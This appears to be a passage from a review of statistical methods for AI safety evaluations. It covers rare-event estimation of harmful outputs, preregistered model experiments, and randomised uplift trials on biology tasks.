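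Real alterations raise the probability of some harmful answers more than others. Suppose half of the risk comes from a second kind of answer, which the altered model gives only once in 100,000 samples. In 99.5% of runs of 500 samples, none of these answers appears, and the estimate is half the true rate. In the remaining 0.5%, one appears with a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. The estimate is right on average over all runs, but too low in almost every run. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain that language models are prone to this problem because the weight of a response is a product over all its words, so small mismatches multiply. Their method handles events as rare as one in a billion on small models. With 128 samples on GPT-2, 95% of its estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were, on average,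 within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

The sample size for importance sampling depends on both the rate and how much the importance weights vary, and the evaluator needs a pilot to estimate that variation. Angell and colleagues found that their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The comparison is weakest for the rarest cases, because a single harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from about 0.0003% to 0.06%. They also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are below one in a billion, too low to check with any feasible number of direct samples. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

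Another family of methods, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event might become six successive events, each with a probability of 1 in 10. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested a version on very small models. It often beat the best existing method when underestimates and overestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate. Some other estimators returned exactly zero for real risks. Safety evaluators should therefore decide which error is worse before they compare methods.

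### Widening the definition of harm after the run

If criteria drift changes the grading rule, an evaluator who sampled responses directly can regrade them all and get a valid estimate of the new rate. With importance sampling, regrading can still give a poor estimate, because the altered model was built to produce more of the answers that counted as harmful under the old rule.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured the effect on a small model that writes children's stories, using a classifier to score each story's toxicity. At the original threshold, the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was within about 3% of the reference rate. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, the true rate rose more than sixfold, and the estimate was 58% too low. The estimate from a second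 method of the same type was 61% too low.

Their alternative, weighted ensemble sampling, draws every word from the original model. At set points it copies the unfinished responses that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased for any definition of harm, including one chosen later. Three of the four versions they tested stayed within about 3% of the reference after the change, and the fourth was 14% too high. The gain in efficiency is smaller, though. On another story prompt, the best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. An evaluator who prefers importance sampling can instead build the altered model around the broadest definition of harm they might adopt, because it will then also cover the harmful answers under any narrower definition.

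## Preregistered experiments on language models

Evaluators can preregister an experiment by publishing a dated plan that fixes the grading rule, the sample size and the test before they collect any responses. Preregistration is long established in clinical trials and has spread through psychology, but few researchers have applied it to language models. The existing registered studies show how closely researchers keep to their plans and how much the sample size depends on the parts they change.

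### How often evaluations report a test

Most published benchmarks include no statistical test that readers could check. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) had already presented evidence that underpowered experiments were widespread in language research, and Basile and colleagues still describe many evaluations as underpowered in 2026.

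In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) preregistered an audit of published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. None of the 16 eligible claims came with a margin, set in advance, for what counts as equal performance, or with item-by-item results for the tasks it covered. Five came with too little information for a reader to assess them at any sample size.

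### A registered study of 60,112 responses

The most detailed registered experiment on model safety is by Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. A scaffold is software that wraps a model in extra steps, and Gringras asked whether scaffolds change safety scores. Six models answered the same cases in four configurations:

- a direct call to the model
- ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons and may use simple tools
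- a multi-agent setup, in which a second call criticises the first answer
- map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers

The cases came from four benchmarks, which measure social bias (BBQ), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and whether a model refuses the right requests (XSTest and OR-Bench, combined). The meaning of a "safe" response depends on the benchmark, and on TruthfulQA it is a correct answer. After exclusions, 60,112 responses remained. Direct calls had the highest overall share of safe responses, at 75.9%, followed by ReAct (75.1%), multi-agent (75.0%), and map-reduce (68.6%).

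Gringras calculated the sample size for one test, registered a second and reported a third. The calculation was for a comparison of two proportions and gave 80% power to detect a drop of about 5.8 percentage points for one model, scaffold and benchmark, with 500 cases per group and 90% of responses safe at baseline. The registered analysis was a mixed model with a random term for each case. The published analysis is a logistic regression whose standard errors allow for repeated use of the same case. Gringras reports that diagnostics from the mixed model were not available, and did not fit a matching mixed model, so readers cannot compare the two analyses.

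The switch can hardly matter for map-reduce, where the 95% interval for the drop runs from 6.4 to 8.1 points. It could matter for ReAct and multi-agent, which both showed a drop of 0.8 points with a corrected p-value of 0.017. Removing one of the six models, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the p-value to 0.16 for ReAct and 0.086 for multi-agent. In the study's robustness checks, Gringras replaced ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, and 13 of 54 comparisons went from non-significant to significant even though the estimates stayed the same.

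The paper lists nine departures from the plan. Gringras has resolved four, so the published version follows the registration on prompt placement, grading, the number of revision rounds and the tools available to ReAct. The other five are the new estimator, a sixth model, fewer robustness checks, a main analysis restricted to short contexts, and an output limit for scaffolded runs that a configuration error set at half the registered length. A larger change came in an addendum to the registration. The items first registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about AI, so Gringras registered new ones and kept the old ones as a control.

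### Sizing an equivalence test

Gringras also registered an equivalence margin of 2 points, as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. The original power calculation does not cover the equivalence test. With 500 separate cases per group and 90% of responses safe, the 90% confidence interval would extend about 3.1 points to either side of the estimate. This is too wide to fit inside the margin, so the test would have zero power.

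An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, and both must reject. If the true difference is zero, each may fail only 10% of the time for the pair to have 80% power. The term for power is therefore 1.282 standard errors instead of 0.842:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 - p) / margin²

At a baseline of 90% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives about 3,850 cases per configuration. If the scaffold lowers safety by 0.8 points, the true difference is only 1.2 points from the nearer end of the margin, and about 8,000 cases per configuration are needed.

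Gringras reached these numbers by pooling all models and benchmarks, which gave each configuration about 15,000 responses. The pooled safety rate is nearer 76%, where outcomes vary more, so the study would need about 7,800 independent responses per configuration if the true difference were zero. It had nearly twice that. It also gave every configuration the same cases, which makes the comparison more precise when the two configurations usually agree. The pooled 90% intervals run from -1.19 to -0.30 points for ReAct and from -1.37 to -0.28 for multi-agent, both inside the margin.

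Reusing the same cases helps by different amounts on different benchmarks. A pair is one model's answers to one case with and without the scaffold. Readers can calculate the number of pairs needed from the published intervals.

| Comparison, margin of 2 points, true difference of zero | Needed for 80% power | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cases, 90% safe | 3,850 per configuration | 500 in the original calculation |
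| ReAct against direct calls on BBQ, same cases | about 1,000 pairs | nearly 4,800 |
| ReAct against direct calls on sycophancy, same cases | about 3,900 pairs | about 2,480 |

Gringras found ReAct equivalent to direct calls on both benchmarks. The test on sycophancy had only about a 50% chance of showing equivalence, even if ReAct had no effect.

Sample sizes for equivalence tests are easy to miscalculate. Singh tabulates the number of items needed for paired equivalence tests, but uses a normal quantile of 0.842 while assuming a true difference of zero, which gives about 60% power. In one example, two compressed versions of a model differ by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems and disagree on 17.7% of them. Singh calculates that a margin of 2 points requires 2,730 problems, but 80% power requires about 3,780.

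For rare harmful outputs, the required sample size depends more on the choice of margin than on the formula. If both models in the running example have a rate of 2%, a margin of 2 points requires about 840 unrelated prompts per model, or 2,430 in families of 20. But with that margin, any rise that stays below 4% counts as no difference, even though the evaluation was meant to catch a rise to 4%. A margin of 1 point requires about 3,360 unrelated prompts per model, or 9,740 in families of 20.

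### What pooling hides

The pooled equivalence results describe the average over one mix of benchmarks. On XSTest and OR-Bench, ReAct lowered the score by 5.2 points. Multi-agent lowered the BBQ score by 7.6 points and raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1, changes that largely cancelled out. Of the 12 comparisons on single benchmarks, only four met the 2-point margin.

The pooled multi-agent effect depends on the mix of benchmarks. Weighting the published differences by the number of responses gives an effect of about -3.2 points without TruthfulQA and about +2.3 points without BBQ, both outside the margin. The effect also varied by model, from -3.9 points for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 to +3.8 for Llama 4. The study had ample power only for the pooled result, from which a developer who plans to deploy one model for one purpose learns little.

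### Was the planned effect size pessimistic?

Gringras calls the minimum detectable effect of 5.8 points relatively pessimistic, because the calculation assumes independent responses and the study used each case repeatedly. An appendix gives intervals calculated as if the responses were independent. For ReAct, that 90% interval runs from -1.6 to +0.1 points, compared with -1.2 to -0.3 when Gringras resampled whole cases. Resampling whole cases narrows the interval about as much as having 3.4 times as many independent responses would. The factor is about 2.2 for multi-agent and only about 1.4 for map-reduce, which changed many more answers.

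The claim holds for comparisons within a case, provided that different cases are unrelated. Resampling whole cases does not account for similarity between them. BBQ's questions come from templates, so many differ mainly in the people they describe. If a scaffold affects all versions of a template in the same way, the differences are correlated across cases and the published intervals are too narrow. With families of 20 cases, the gain for ReAct would no longer be statistically significant if the ICC of the differences reached about 0.12. The threshold is about 0.07 for multi-agent and about 0.02 for map-reduce. The planned effect size would also be optimistic. In a comparison between separate prompt families with an outcome ICC of 0.10, the smallest drop that 500 prompts per group could detect would be about 11 points, not 5.8.

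The main equivalence results would probably hold. An ICC of 0.10 in the differences would widen the ReAct interval to about -1.5 to 0.0 points, so the difference would still be inside the margin but no longer significantly below zero. The sycophancy result is less secure, since a design effect of only 1.5 would push its interval past 2 points.

### Specification curves

A specification curve shows the results of many reasonable versions of an analysis in order of size, which addresses the worry that any one version is arbitrary. Gringras registered a menu of 29 analytic choices and planned between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations. The published main curve has 18 combinations. It varies which benchmarks to include (three options), which models to include (three) and whether an unreadable answer counts as unsafe or is excluded (two). A wider exploratory curve varies nine choices over five models,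 for 384 combinations.

Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all 18 versions of the main analysis, with odds ratios from 0.51 to 0.73, where 1 means no effect. In the wider curve, 233 of the 256 versions that include map-reduce (91%) show a significant reduction. The multi-agent results are less stable. The pooled effect in the main analysis is a small loss of safety, yet 74.2% of the exploratory versions show a significant improvement. If Gringras had reported only one version from either curve, readers would have seen a firm result in one direction.

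All the versions of the analysis reuse the same responses, so a single chance imbalance can make hundreds of them significant together. The share of significant versions therefore doesn't measure the strength of the evidence. The registered plan included 500 permutations, which could have shown how often chance produces a curve like the observed one, but the published curves show only the separate results. The choice of versions also matters, because none of the 18 leaves out BBQ or TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks whose removal would change the multi-agent estimate most.

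A specification curve also cannot be used to detect an error common to every version. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, the scoring code looked for a single capital letter as the answer and sometimes picked up the pronoun "I". The measured gap between two products was 48 points, and it fell to 15 after Gringras corrected the code. Gringras found the error by reading the responses next to their scores, not from the curve.

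### Changing the grading rule

The registration specified a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the judge for XSTest and OR-Bench. An earlier version of the paper instead used a keyword rule that looked for typical refusal phrases. The two methods agreed poorly on the 11,622 responses, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Gringras compared how a keyword rule and a judge affected five exploratory findings. Map-reduce made models less likely to refuse safe requests under both, by 15.3 points with the keyword rule and 13.7 with the judge. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated the other four findings. For DeepSeek V3.2, it gave a 14.2-point fall on borderline requests, where the judge gave a rise of 3.6. Under the keyword rule, 39.3% of a set of intermediate steps leaked information that the model should have withheld, compared with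 4.4% under the judge. A larger sample would not have corrected these differences, because they come from how the outcome was defined.

The judge also makes errors. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same label as the judge in 94.7% of 3,451 rows, but GPT-5.2 agreed with it only moderately (kappa 0.49) in a much smaller check on these benchmarks. Singh found that scoring had an even larger effect in an exploratory test on mathematics problems. Changing the filter that extracts the final answer raised one model's score from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its responses were the same.

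### What registration did and did not prevent

Gringras had registered the 2-point margin and four specific predictions, so the margin could not be adjusted quietly and the failures could not be left out. Only the prediction that the multi-agent setup would reduce sycophancy held, and the paper reports the other three as unconfirmed. The registration also let readers see that the keyword rule departed from the plan. Otherwise, the rule would have looked like an ordinary choice of method.

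Registration did not prevent the departures, and it could not ensure that the outcome measured safety. Map-reduce removed the answer options from most intermediate questions, so part of its 7.3-point effect may come from the change in task. In a later test on BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none for a fifth. In a separate comparison, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than most scaffold effects.

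*IatroBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark by Gringras, measures the medical information that models leave out. Its registered plan excluded pilot data from the main analysis, but 540 of the 785 scores from one grading method came from a pilot. The plan also included a check of that method against physicians, which was not done. The paper discloses both in a table that lists each planned test beside the one actually run, so readers can easily judge how much of the original plan remains.

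Following a plan strictly can reduce statistical power. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, registered a narrow rule for which performance figures to count. The rule left two tests with too few papers. A broader rule would have helped, but the plan did not include one, so the audit does not report results under one. A plan can avoid this problem by naming a fallback definition and the number of cases below which it applies.

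The penalty for deviating from a preregistration can also be too blunt. The fourth experiment in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) had a registered rule that any recorded deviation would make every claim "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, and the paper gives no confirmatory verdicts for that experiment. Such a rule is honest, but it treats trivial deviations like serious ones and discourages researchers from recording small ones. A better rule would specify which claims each kind of deviation affects.

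*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) enforced its plan with software that blocked data collection until someone had signed the registration and the models matched the registered list. Outsiders cannot verify the signature from the released files alone. The study also required a 95% interval, rather than the standard 90%, to fit inside its equivalence margin. By the formula above, that takes about 23% more data for the same power.

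Authors can also disclose the lack of a plan. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) states that the hypotheses for one of its studies were put into their final wording after the results were known, and that its equivalence analyses were added after a review of the first draft. It asks readers to treat the analyses as exploratory. This warns readers but does not restore the 5% false-alarm rate.

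### The case for registering AI experiments

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that preregistration matters more for language models than for human participants, because trying another prompt or model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro demonstrated the risk of choosing among results afterwards by testing for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

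Some economists argue that preregistration achieves little when anyone can repeat an experiment for a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap repetition makes it easy to try many alternatives without disclosing them. Publishing the code lets others reproduce the reported analysis, but it does not show how many alternatives the researcher tried first.

A harder objection is that researchers can explore freely and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro's template asks them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, and whether the results shaped the hypotheses, but this relies on their honesty. Researchers studying people usually have to recruit new participants after registering, whereas those studying an existing language model may already have seen nearly the same responses that the registered experiment will collect.

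### Registering before the next model exists

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop their method on current models, then register it along with a rule for which future models are eligible. The researchers run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so they cannot tune their prompts to that model before registering.

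Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models classified 100 scientific reviews from 2020, presumably all written by people, as human or AI-generated. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. The researchers tried 11 prompts and settings on each model. They counted a "hack" when the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

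The researchers used fixed thresholds instead of p-values, partly because a p-value is uninformative when the null hypothesis is a rate of exactly zero. Across 20 models, 17 of 23 hacks on the review task failed on the next model, as did 32 of 44 on the diary task. The researchers registered the protocol on 25 March 2026, and the next eligible model was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven settings that had produced a hack on the previous model failed on it. Across all six later models, 13 settings crossed a threshold and had a later model to test them on, and ten of those failed on that model, by a count from the published results.

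On the diary task, 27% of hacks carried over to the next model, but about 24% of all valid results crossed the threshold, so a setting that had worked once was hardly more likely to work again than any other. A model that guessed at random on 100 diaries would choose the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of runs. A one-sided test at the 5% level would require 59%, and only two of the 44 hacks reached that. Many of the hacks were probably chance results that would have disappeared on fresh diaries with the same model. On the review task, 26% of hacks carried over, while only 12% of all results crossed the threshold, so some settings did have a lasting effect on that task.

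The protocol's protection seems to come mostly from committing to one setting. Four of the six later models still had at least one setting that produced a hack, so a researcher who could search all 11 settings on the new model would often have found one. Thomas and colleagues make the same argument against relying only on waiting for a newer model. They also found that, in the diary task, the protocol had about as much power to detect real effects as repeating the measurement on the same model. The median wait for a new eligible model was about 10 days.

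The evidence covers only two yes-or-no tasks with 100 items each, and models from four companies. A researcher might also register several plans privately and reveal only the one that worked, unless the registry eventually makes all of them public.

Preregistration suits safety comparisons because a developer can register the prompts, grading rule and test before training of the new model ends. But the old model's results are already available and can bias the comparison. Suppose the old model has a true harmful-output rate of 2% on each of five topics, with 500 unrelated prompts per topic, and the evaluator registers the topic where the old model did best. The old model's recorded rate on that topic will average about 1.3%, so an equally safe new model will appear about 0.7 percentage points worse on average. The evaluator can avoid this by registering new prompts for the chosen topic and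 running both models on them.

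## Randomised trials with people

To measure harmful assistance directly, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how well they do. They call the difference *uplift*. A harmful-output rate doesn't measure uplift because it only describes what the model writes, and a person might have found the same information with a search engine.

In these trials, the participant takes the place of the prompt family. Each person usually attempts several tasks, and scores from the same person tend to be similar because some people are more able than others. Each person is assigned to only one group, so the comparison is between people and the full design effect applies. Suppose 25 people each attempt five tasks and the ICC is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so their 125 scores provide about as much information as 42 independent scores. Adding more tasks per person cannot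 raise that number above 50.

More precision therefore requires more people, which is expensive. The largest laboratory trial so far cost $1.9 million for 153 participants, according to one of its senior authors in a commentary for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. An evaluator who chose the wrong test for a set of prompts can often run more prompts, but few can repeat a trial this expensive.

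### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early public trial of this kind. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, but its analysis shows how much depends on the choice of test. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each cohort had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. Everyone completed five written tasks. OpenAI compared the groups on five metrics: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty.

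OpenAI limited the number of participants to 100 because of cost, time and information hazards (the harm that can come from spreading dangerous knowledge), not because of a power calculation. Every extra participant is one more person who has studied how to create a biological threat, so enlarging the sample adds a risk that enlarging a prompt set does not. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people it could detect only very large effects.

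With GPT-4, average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 higher among the students. OpenAI ran one-sided t tests for each metric, task and cohort, and no difference was significant after a Bonferroni correction. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had assessed only that metric and applied no correction.

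The three analyses below have very different minimum detectable effects. For two groups of n people, the MDE in standard deviations of the outcome is

MDE = (z for the level + z for the power) × √(2/n)

OpenAI does not state how many tests the correction covered. The first row assumes 50, one for each combination of five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts, so each test uses a 0.1% significance level.

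| Analysis, one-sided | People per group | MDE at 80% power | Power if the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 50 corrected tests | 25 | 1.11 | 9% |
| One test in one cohort | 25 | 0.70 | 55% |
| One test with both cohorts pooled | 50 | 0.50 | 80% |

A test that pooled the experts and students would average the effects of two different treatments, because the experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version.

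A test of average accuracy across the five tasks is also less noisy than a test of one task. Suppose people's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, and the model raises every score by half a standard deviation. Average scores vary less between people than scores on a single task, so the same improvement is 0.65 standard deviations of the average. In one cohort, the test of the average then has 74% power, compared with 55% for the test of one task. If the model helps with only one of the five tasks, however, the test of the average has about 12% power.

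### Marcus's objection

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction hid a real result. In his view, Bonferroni is meant for studies in which a researcher tests many unrelated hypotheses and reports whichever one works, whereas the obvious question in this study, from the start, was whether access to a model makes people more accurate. Marcus wanted a single t test of overall accuracy, and called the correction the opposite of p-hacking because it made a result look weaker than it was.

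He is right that a correction across 50 tests is a poor fit for the main question. It suits a reader who wants to know exactly which metric, task and cohort changed, but a safety team mostly wants to know whether the model helps at all. He is also right that a non-significant difference between groups of 25 does not show that GPT-4 is safe.

His own test has a weakness because he too chose it after the results were known. Total accuracy is a natural choice, but so is total completeness, or the number of the five tasks on which a person scored at least 8 out of 10. OpenAI tried this last measure and found no significant difference, even among the experts. Two sensible totals from the same answers therefore led to different conclusions. OpenAI's report cites no plan published in advance, so readers also cannot tell whether the researchers chose the correction before or after seeing the data.

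Marcus also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it reached the 8-point threshold. Five fair coins all land tails only one time in 32, so he considered even this crude measure significant. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the group with GPT-4 included stronger biologists by chance, it would probably lead on every task. If the five differences had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, all of them would favour GPT-4 by chance one time in six.

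On one task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Marcus described this as a fourfold increase that deserved follow-up. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17. Detecting a rise from 4% to 16% with 80% power would take about 75 people per group.

A plan written beforehand could have answered most of Marcus's objection with little effort. If it had named total accuracy as the main outcome and corrected only for the two cohorts, the minimum detectable effect would have been 0.79 standard deviations instead of 1.11. Marcus called for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test. That study would need about 50 people per group to detect an effect of half a standard deviation with 80% power.

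### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

OpenAI raised a broader problem with its own analysis. Many statistical methods aim to limit false positives, but in an evaluation of dangerous capabilities a false negative may be much worse, because it means the warning system has failed.

The significance level should depend on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Suppose that before the study, an effect of half a standard deviation and no effect are equally likely, and that each group has 25 people. A one-sided test at the 5% level then gives the lowest expected loss only if a false alarm is about four times as bad as a miss. For the 0.1% level, which comes from correcting for 50 tests, a false alarm would have to be about 49 times as bad. OpenAI believes the reverse, that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

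If a miss is instead five times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to raise the alarm whenever the group with the model has the higher average. This would miss only about 4% of real effects of that size, but it would also flag half of all harmless models. The rule makes sense for choosing which models to examine more closely, if there are enough resources to do so, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to withhold a model.

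Recruiting more people reduces both errors. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends 95% power at the 5% level for the smallest effect that would matter for safety. In a one-sided test, this takes 1.75 times as many people as 80% power, so the follow-up to the GPT-4 study would need about 87 per group instead of 50. In the running example, which uses a two-sided test, the requirement rises from 1,139 to 1,885 unrelated prompts per model, or to 5,465 if the prompts come in families of 20.

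Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to correct leniently for multiple tests and to report both raw and corrected p-values. Reporting both would have helped readers of the GPT-4 study, who learned only from a footnote that the correction made a difference. The harm from missing a real effect is a reason to loosen the threshold, but the threshold still needs to be set in advance. Otherwise, a developer who hopes for a non-significant result can choose the stricter correction.

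### A laboratory trial with 153 people

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could carry out laboratory work, which written answers do not show. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Of the 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, 76 could use only the internet and 77 could also use the leading language models of the time. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

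In the internet group 5 people did (6.6%), and in the model group 4 did (5.2%). The one-sided p-value was 0.759.

#### Why the sample was too small

The researchers had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. For 90% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level, those rates require about 75 people per arm. A separate survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues mention this forecast just before the figure of 75 per arm, but the forecast would have required more people:

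n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 0.15² ≈ 115

The table extends this calculation to the internet group's actual success rate. The planned effect multiplied the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.9. The third row applies the same factor to the lower rate.

| Assumption | Success without and with a model | People per arm for 90% power | Power with 76 per arm |
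|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's plan | 18.8% and 40.4% | about 75 | 91% |
| The experts' forecast | 12% and 27% | about 115 | 77% |
| Observed internet rate, odds multiplied by 2.9 | 6.6% and 17.1% | about 160 | 65% |
| Observed internet rate, odds doubled | 6.6% and 12.3% | about 440 | 34% |

Most of the error came from two tasks. In the internet group, 55% succeeded at cell culture, close to the 53% assumed in the plan. Only 18% and 12% succeeded at the other two core tasks, compared with assumed rates of 58.5% and 42%. Such errors compound when the outcome requires success at every task. If success at each task had been independent, about 1.2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual figure was higher because people who succeeded at one task tended to succeed at others, and because one task was open only to those who had succeeded at cell culture.

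Active Site notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead, but it would have needed 13 in total for a significant difference.

#### Decisions made during the trial

The researchers registered the trial before it began, with a two-proportion z test as the main analysis. They registered a detailed analysis plan after the start but before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which group. By then they knew that successes were rare, so the plan replaced the z test with Fisher's exact test. After the study ended, but still before unblinding, they lowered the success threshold for one core task to a fifth of its original value. They explained that participants had received too little material to reach the old threshold, and they based the new one on what their own staff could achieve.

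The investigators, the statistician and the people who assessed the outcomes did not know who had used a model, so they could not have made either change to favour one group. Two coordinators did know, but they collected samples and took no part in the design, assessment or analysis. The switch of test also made no practical difference, since the z test would have given a p-value of about 0.64.

However, lowering the threshold changed the question. The planned power applied to success under the original definition, and a looser definition has a different base rate. Here, the looser definition could only increase the number of successes, and there were still too few.

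#### One task, several p-values

Cell culture was the task with the clearest difference, and its p-value depends on who counts and what the test measures.

| Analysis of the cell-culture task | P-value |
|---|---|
| Reached an intermediate milestone, everyone randomised | 0.099 |
| Completed the task, everyone randomised | 0.059 |
| Completed the task, only people who met the attendance rule | 0.025 |
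| Average time to completion, everyone randomised | 0.02 |
| Log-rank test of time to completion, everyone randomised | 0.012 |

Among everyone randomised, 53 of 77 people with a model completed the task, compared with 42 of 76 without one. The attendance rule, which required at least 35 of the 39 sessions in nearly all cases, removed 25 people, only four of whom had completed the task (two from each group). Removing these 25 people widened the gap between the groups from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points.

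The first figure, 0.059, is the better guide to the effect of giving people access to a model, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable. Attendance is determined after assignment and may depend on the treatment. For example, someone who makes no progress without a model might stop coming. Hong and colleagues specified both analyses in advance and made the one with all participants primary, so readers can see that 0.025 was the supporting result.

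The analysis plan also included time to completion as an exploratory outcome. People with a model finished cell culture about six days sooner on average. Measuring time can detect that a model speeds people up even when many in both groups eventually succeed, so it may well have been the better outcome for this task. A future trial could make it the main outcome.

The researchers did not correct for having four secondary outcomes, one for each of the tasks that followed a preliminary exercise. They argued that each task reflects a distinct skill. This resembles Rubin's position that only the tests behind a particular claim count towards its error rate. Skipping the correction is reasonable for a claim about cell culture alone. For the claim that models help novices with at least one of the four tasks, a Bonferroni correction would set the significance threshold at 1.25%, and neither completion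 result would be significant.

#### Power calculated afterwards

Hong and colleagues report that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks and 73% to detect a tripling. They calculated these figures after the trial but took only the base rate from its data. They would have wanted to detect a doubling or tripling whatever the trial found, so these figures are not observed power. Observed power would use the observed fall from 6.6% to 5.2%, which gives about 2% for a one-sided test for an increase.

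The published figures may be slightly too high. The usual approximate formula gives 34% and 67%, and Fisher's exact test is more conservative than that formula when successes are rare.

Whether the trial was underpowered also depends on which effect matters. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase in performance as an example of a threshold for safety concern. From a base rate of 6.6%, a fivefold increase would raise the success rate to 33%. Detecting that with 95% power takes about 45 people per arm, and the trial had more than enough. But a ratio doesn't work well as a threshold when tasks differ in difficulty. In cell culture, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so no model could double the success rate.

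#### Pooling the tasks after the results

Because so few people completed the core tasks, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which they describe as post hoc. The model includes a skill level for each participant, so that repeated successes by one person do not count as independent evidence, and the estimate for each task also draws on results from the others. For a typical task of this kind, access to language models multiplies the success rate by an estimated 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value lies in this range with 95% probability if the Bayesian model and its prior assumptions are right.

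The pooled estimate is above 1, while the main result was slightly below 1. They differ because the main result depends on the nine people who succeeded, whereas the pooled estimate uses all five tasks, and the model group did better on four of them. This analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models help, which is roughly as strong as a one-sided p-value of 0.15. Hong and colleagues chose this statistical model from four by checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit, and the other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates. That makes it less likely that the choice of statistical model produced the result, but they still decided to pool the tasks after the main test had failed.

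The researchers also split the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of them, more people with a language model than without one had completed the step. Like the five tasks in the GPT-4 study, these steps are not separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few persistent participants can put their group ahead at every step. A statistical model that treats progress as an ordered scale avoids this problem. It gave probabilities of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that access to language models helped people get further. A future trial could register such a scale as its main outcome, because it also records the progress of people who never finish.

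#### What the result rules out

The 95% interval for the difference in the main outcome runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points to a rise of 6.9. This excludes the 21.6-point rise in the plan and the 15-point rise that experts forecast. However, the interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the experts' forecast of 2.25. The experts were clearly wrong about how often novices would succeed, but they may have been right about how many times more often novices would succeed with a model.

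According to the commentary for METR, the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That is a fair response to the low absolute rates. It would be less justified to conclude that models make no proportional difference, or to extend the lower estimates to the stronger models released since then.

### Other trials

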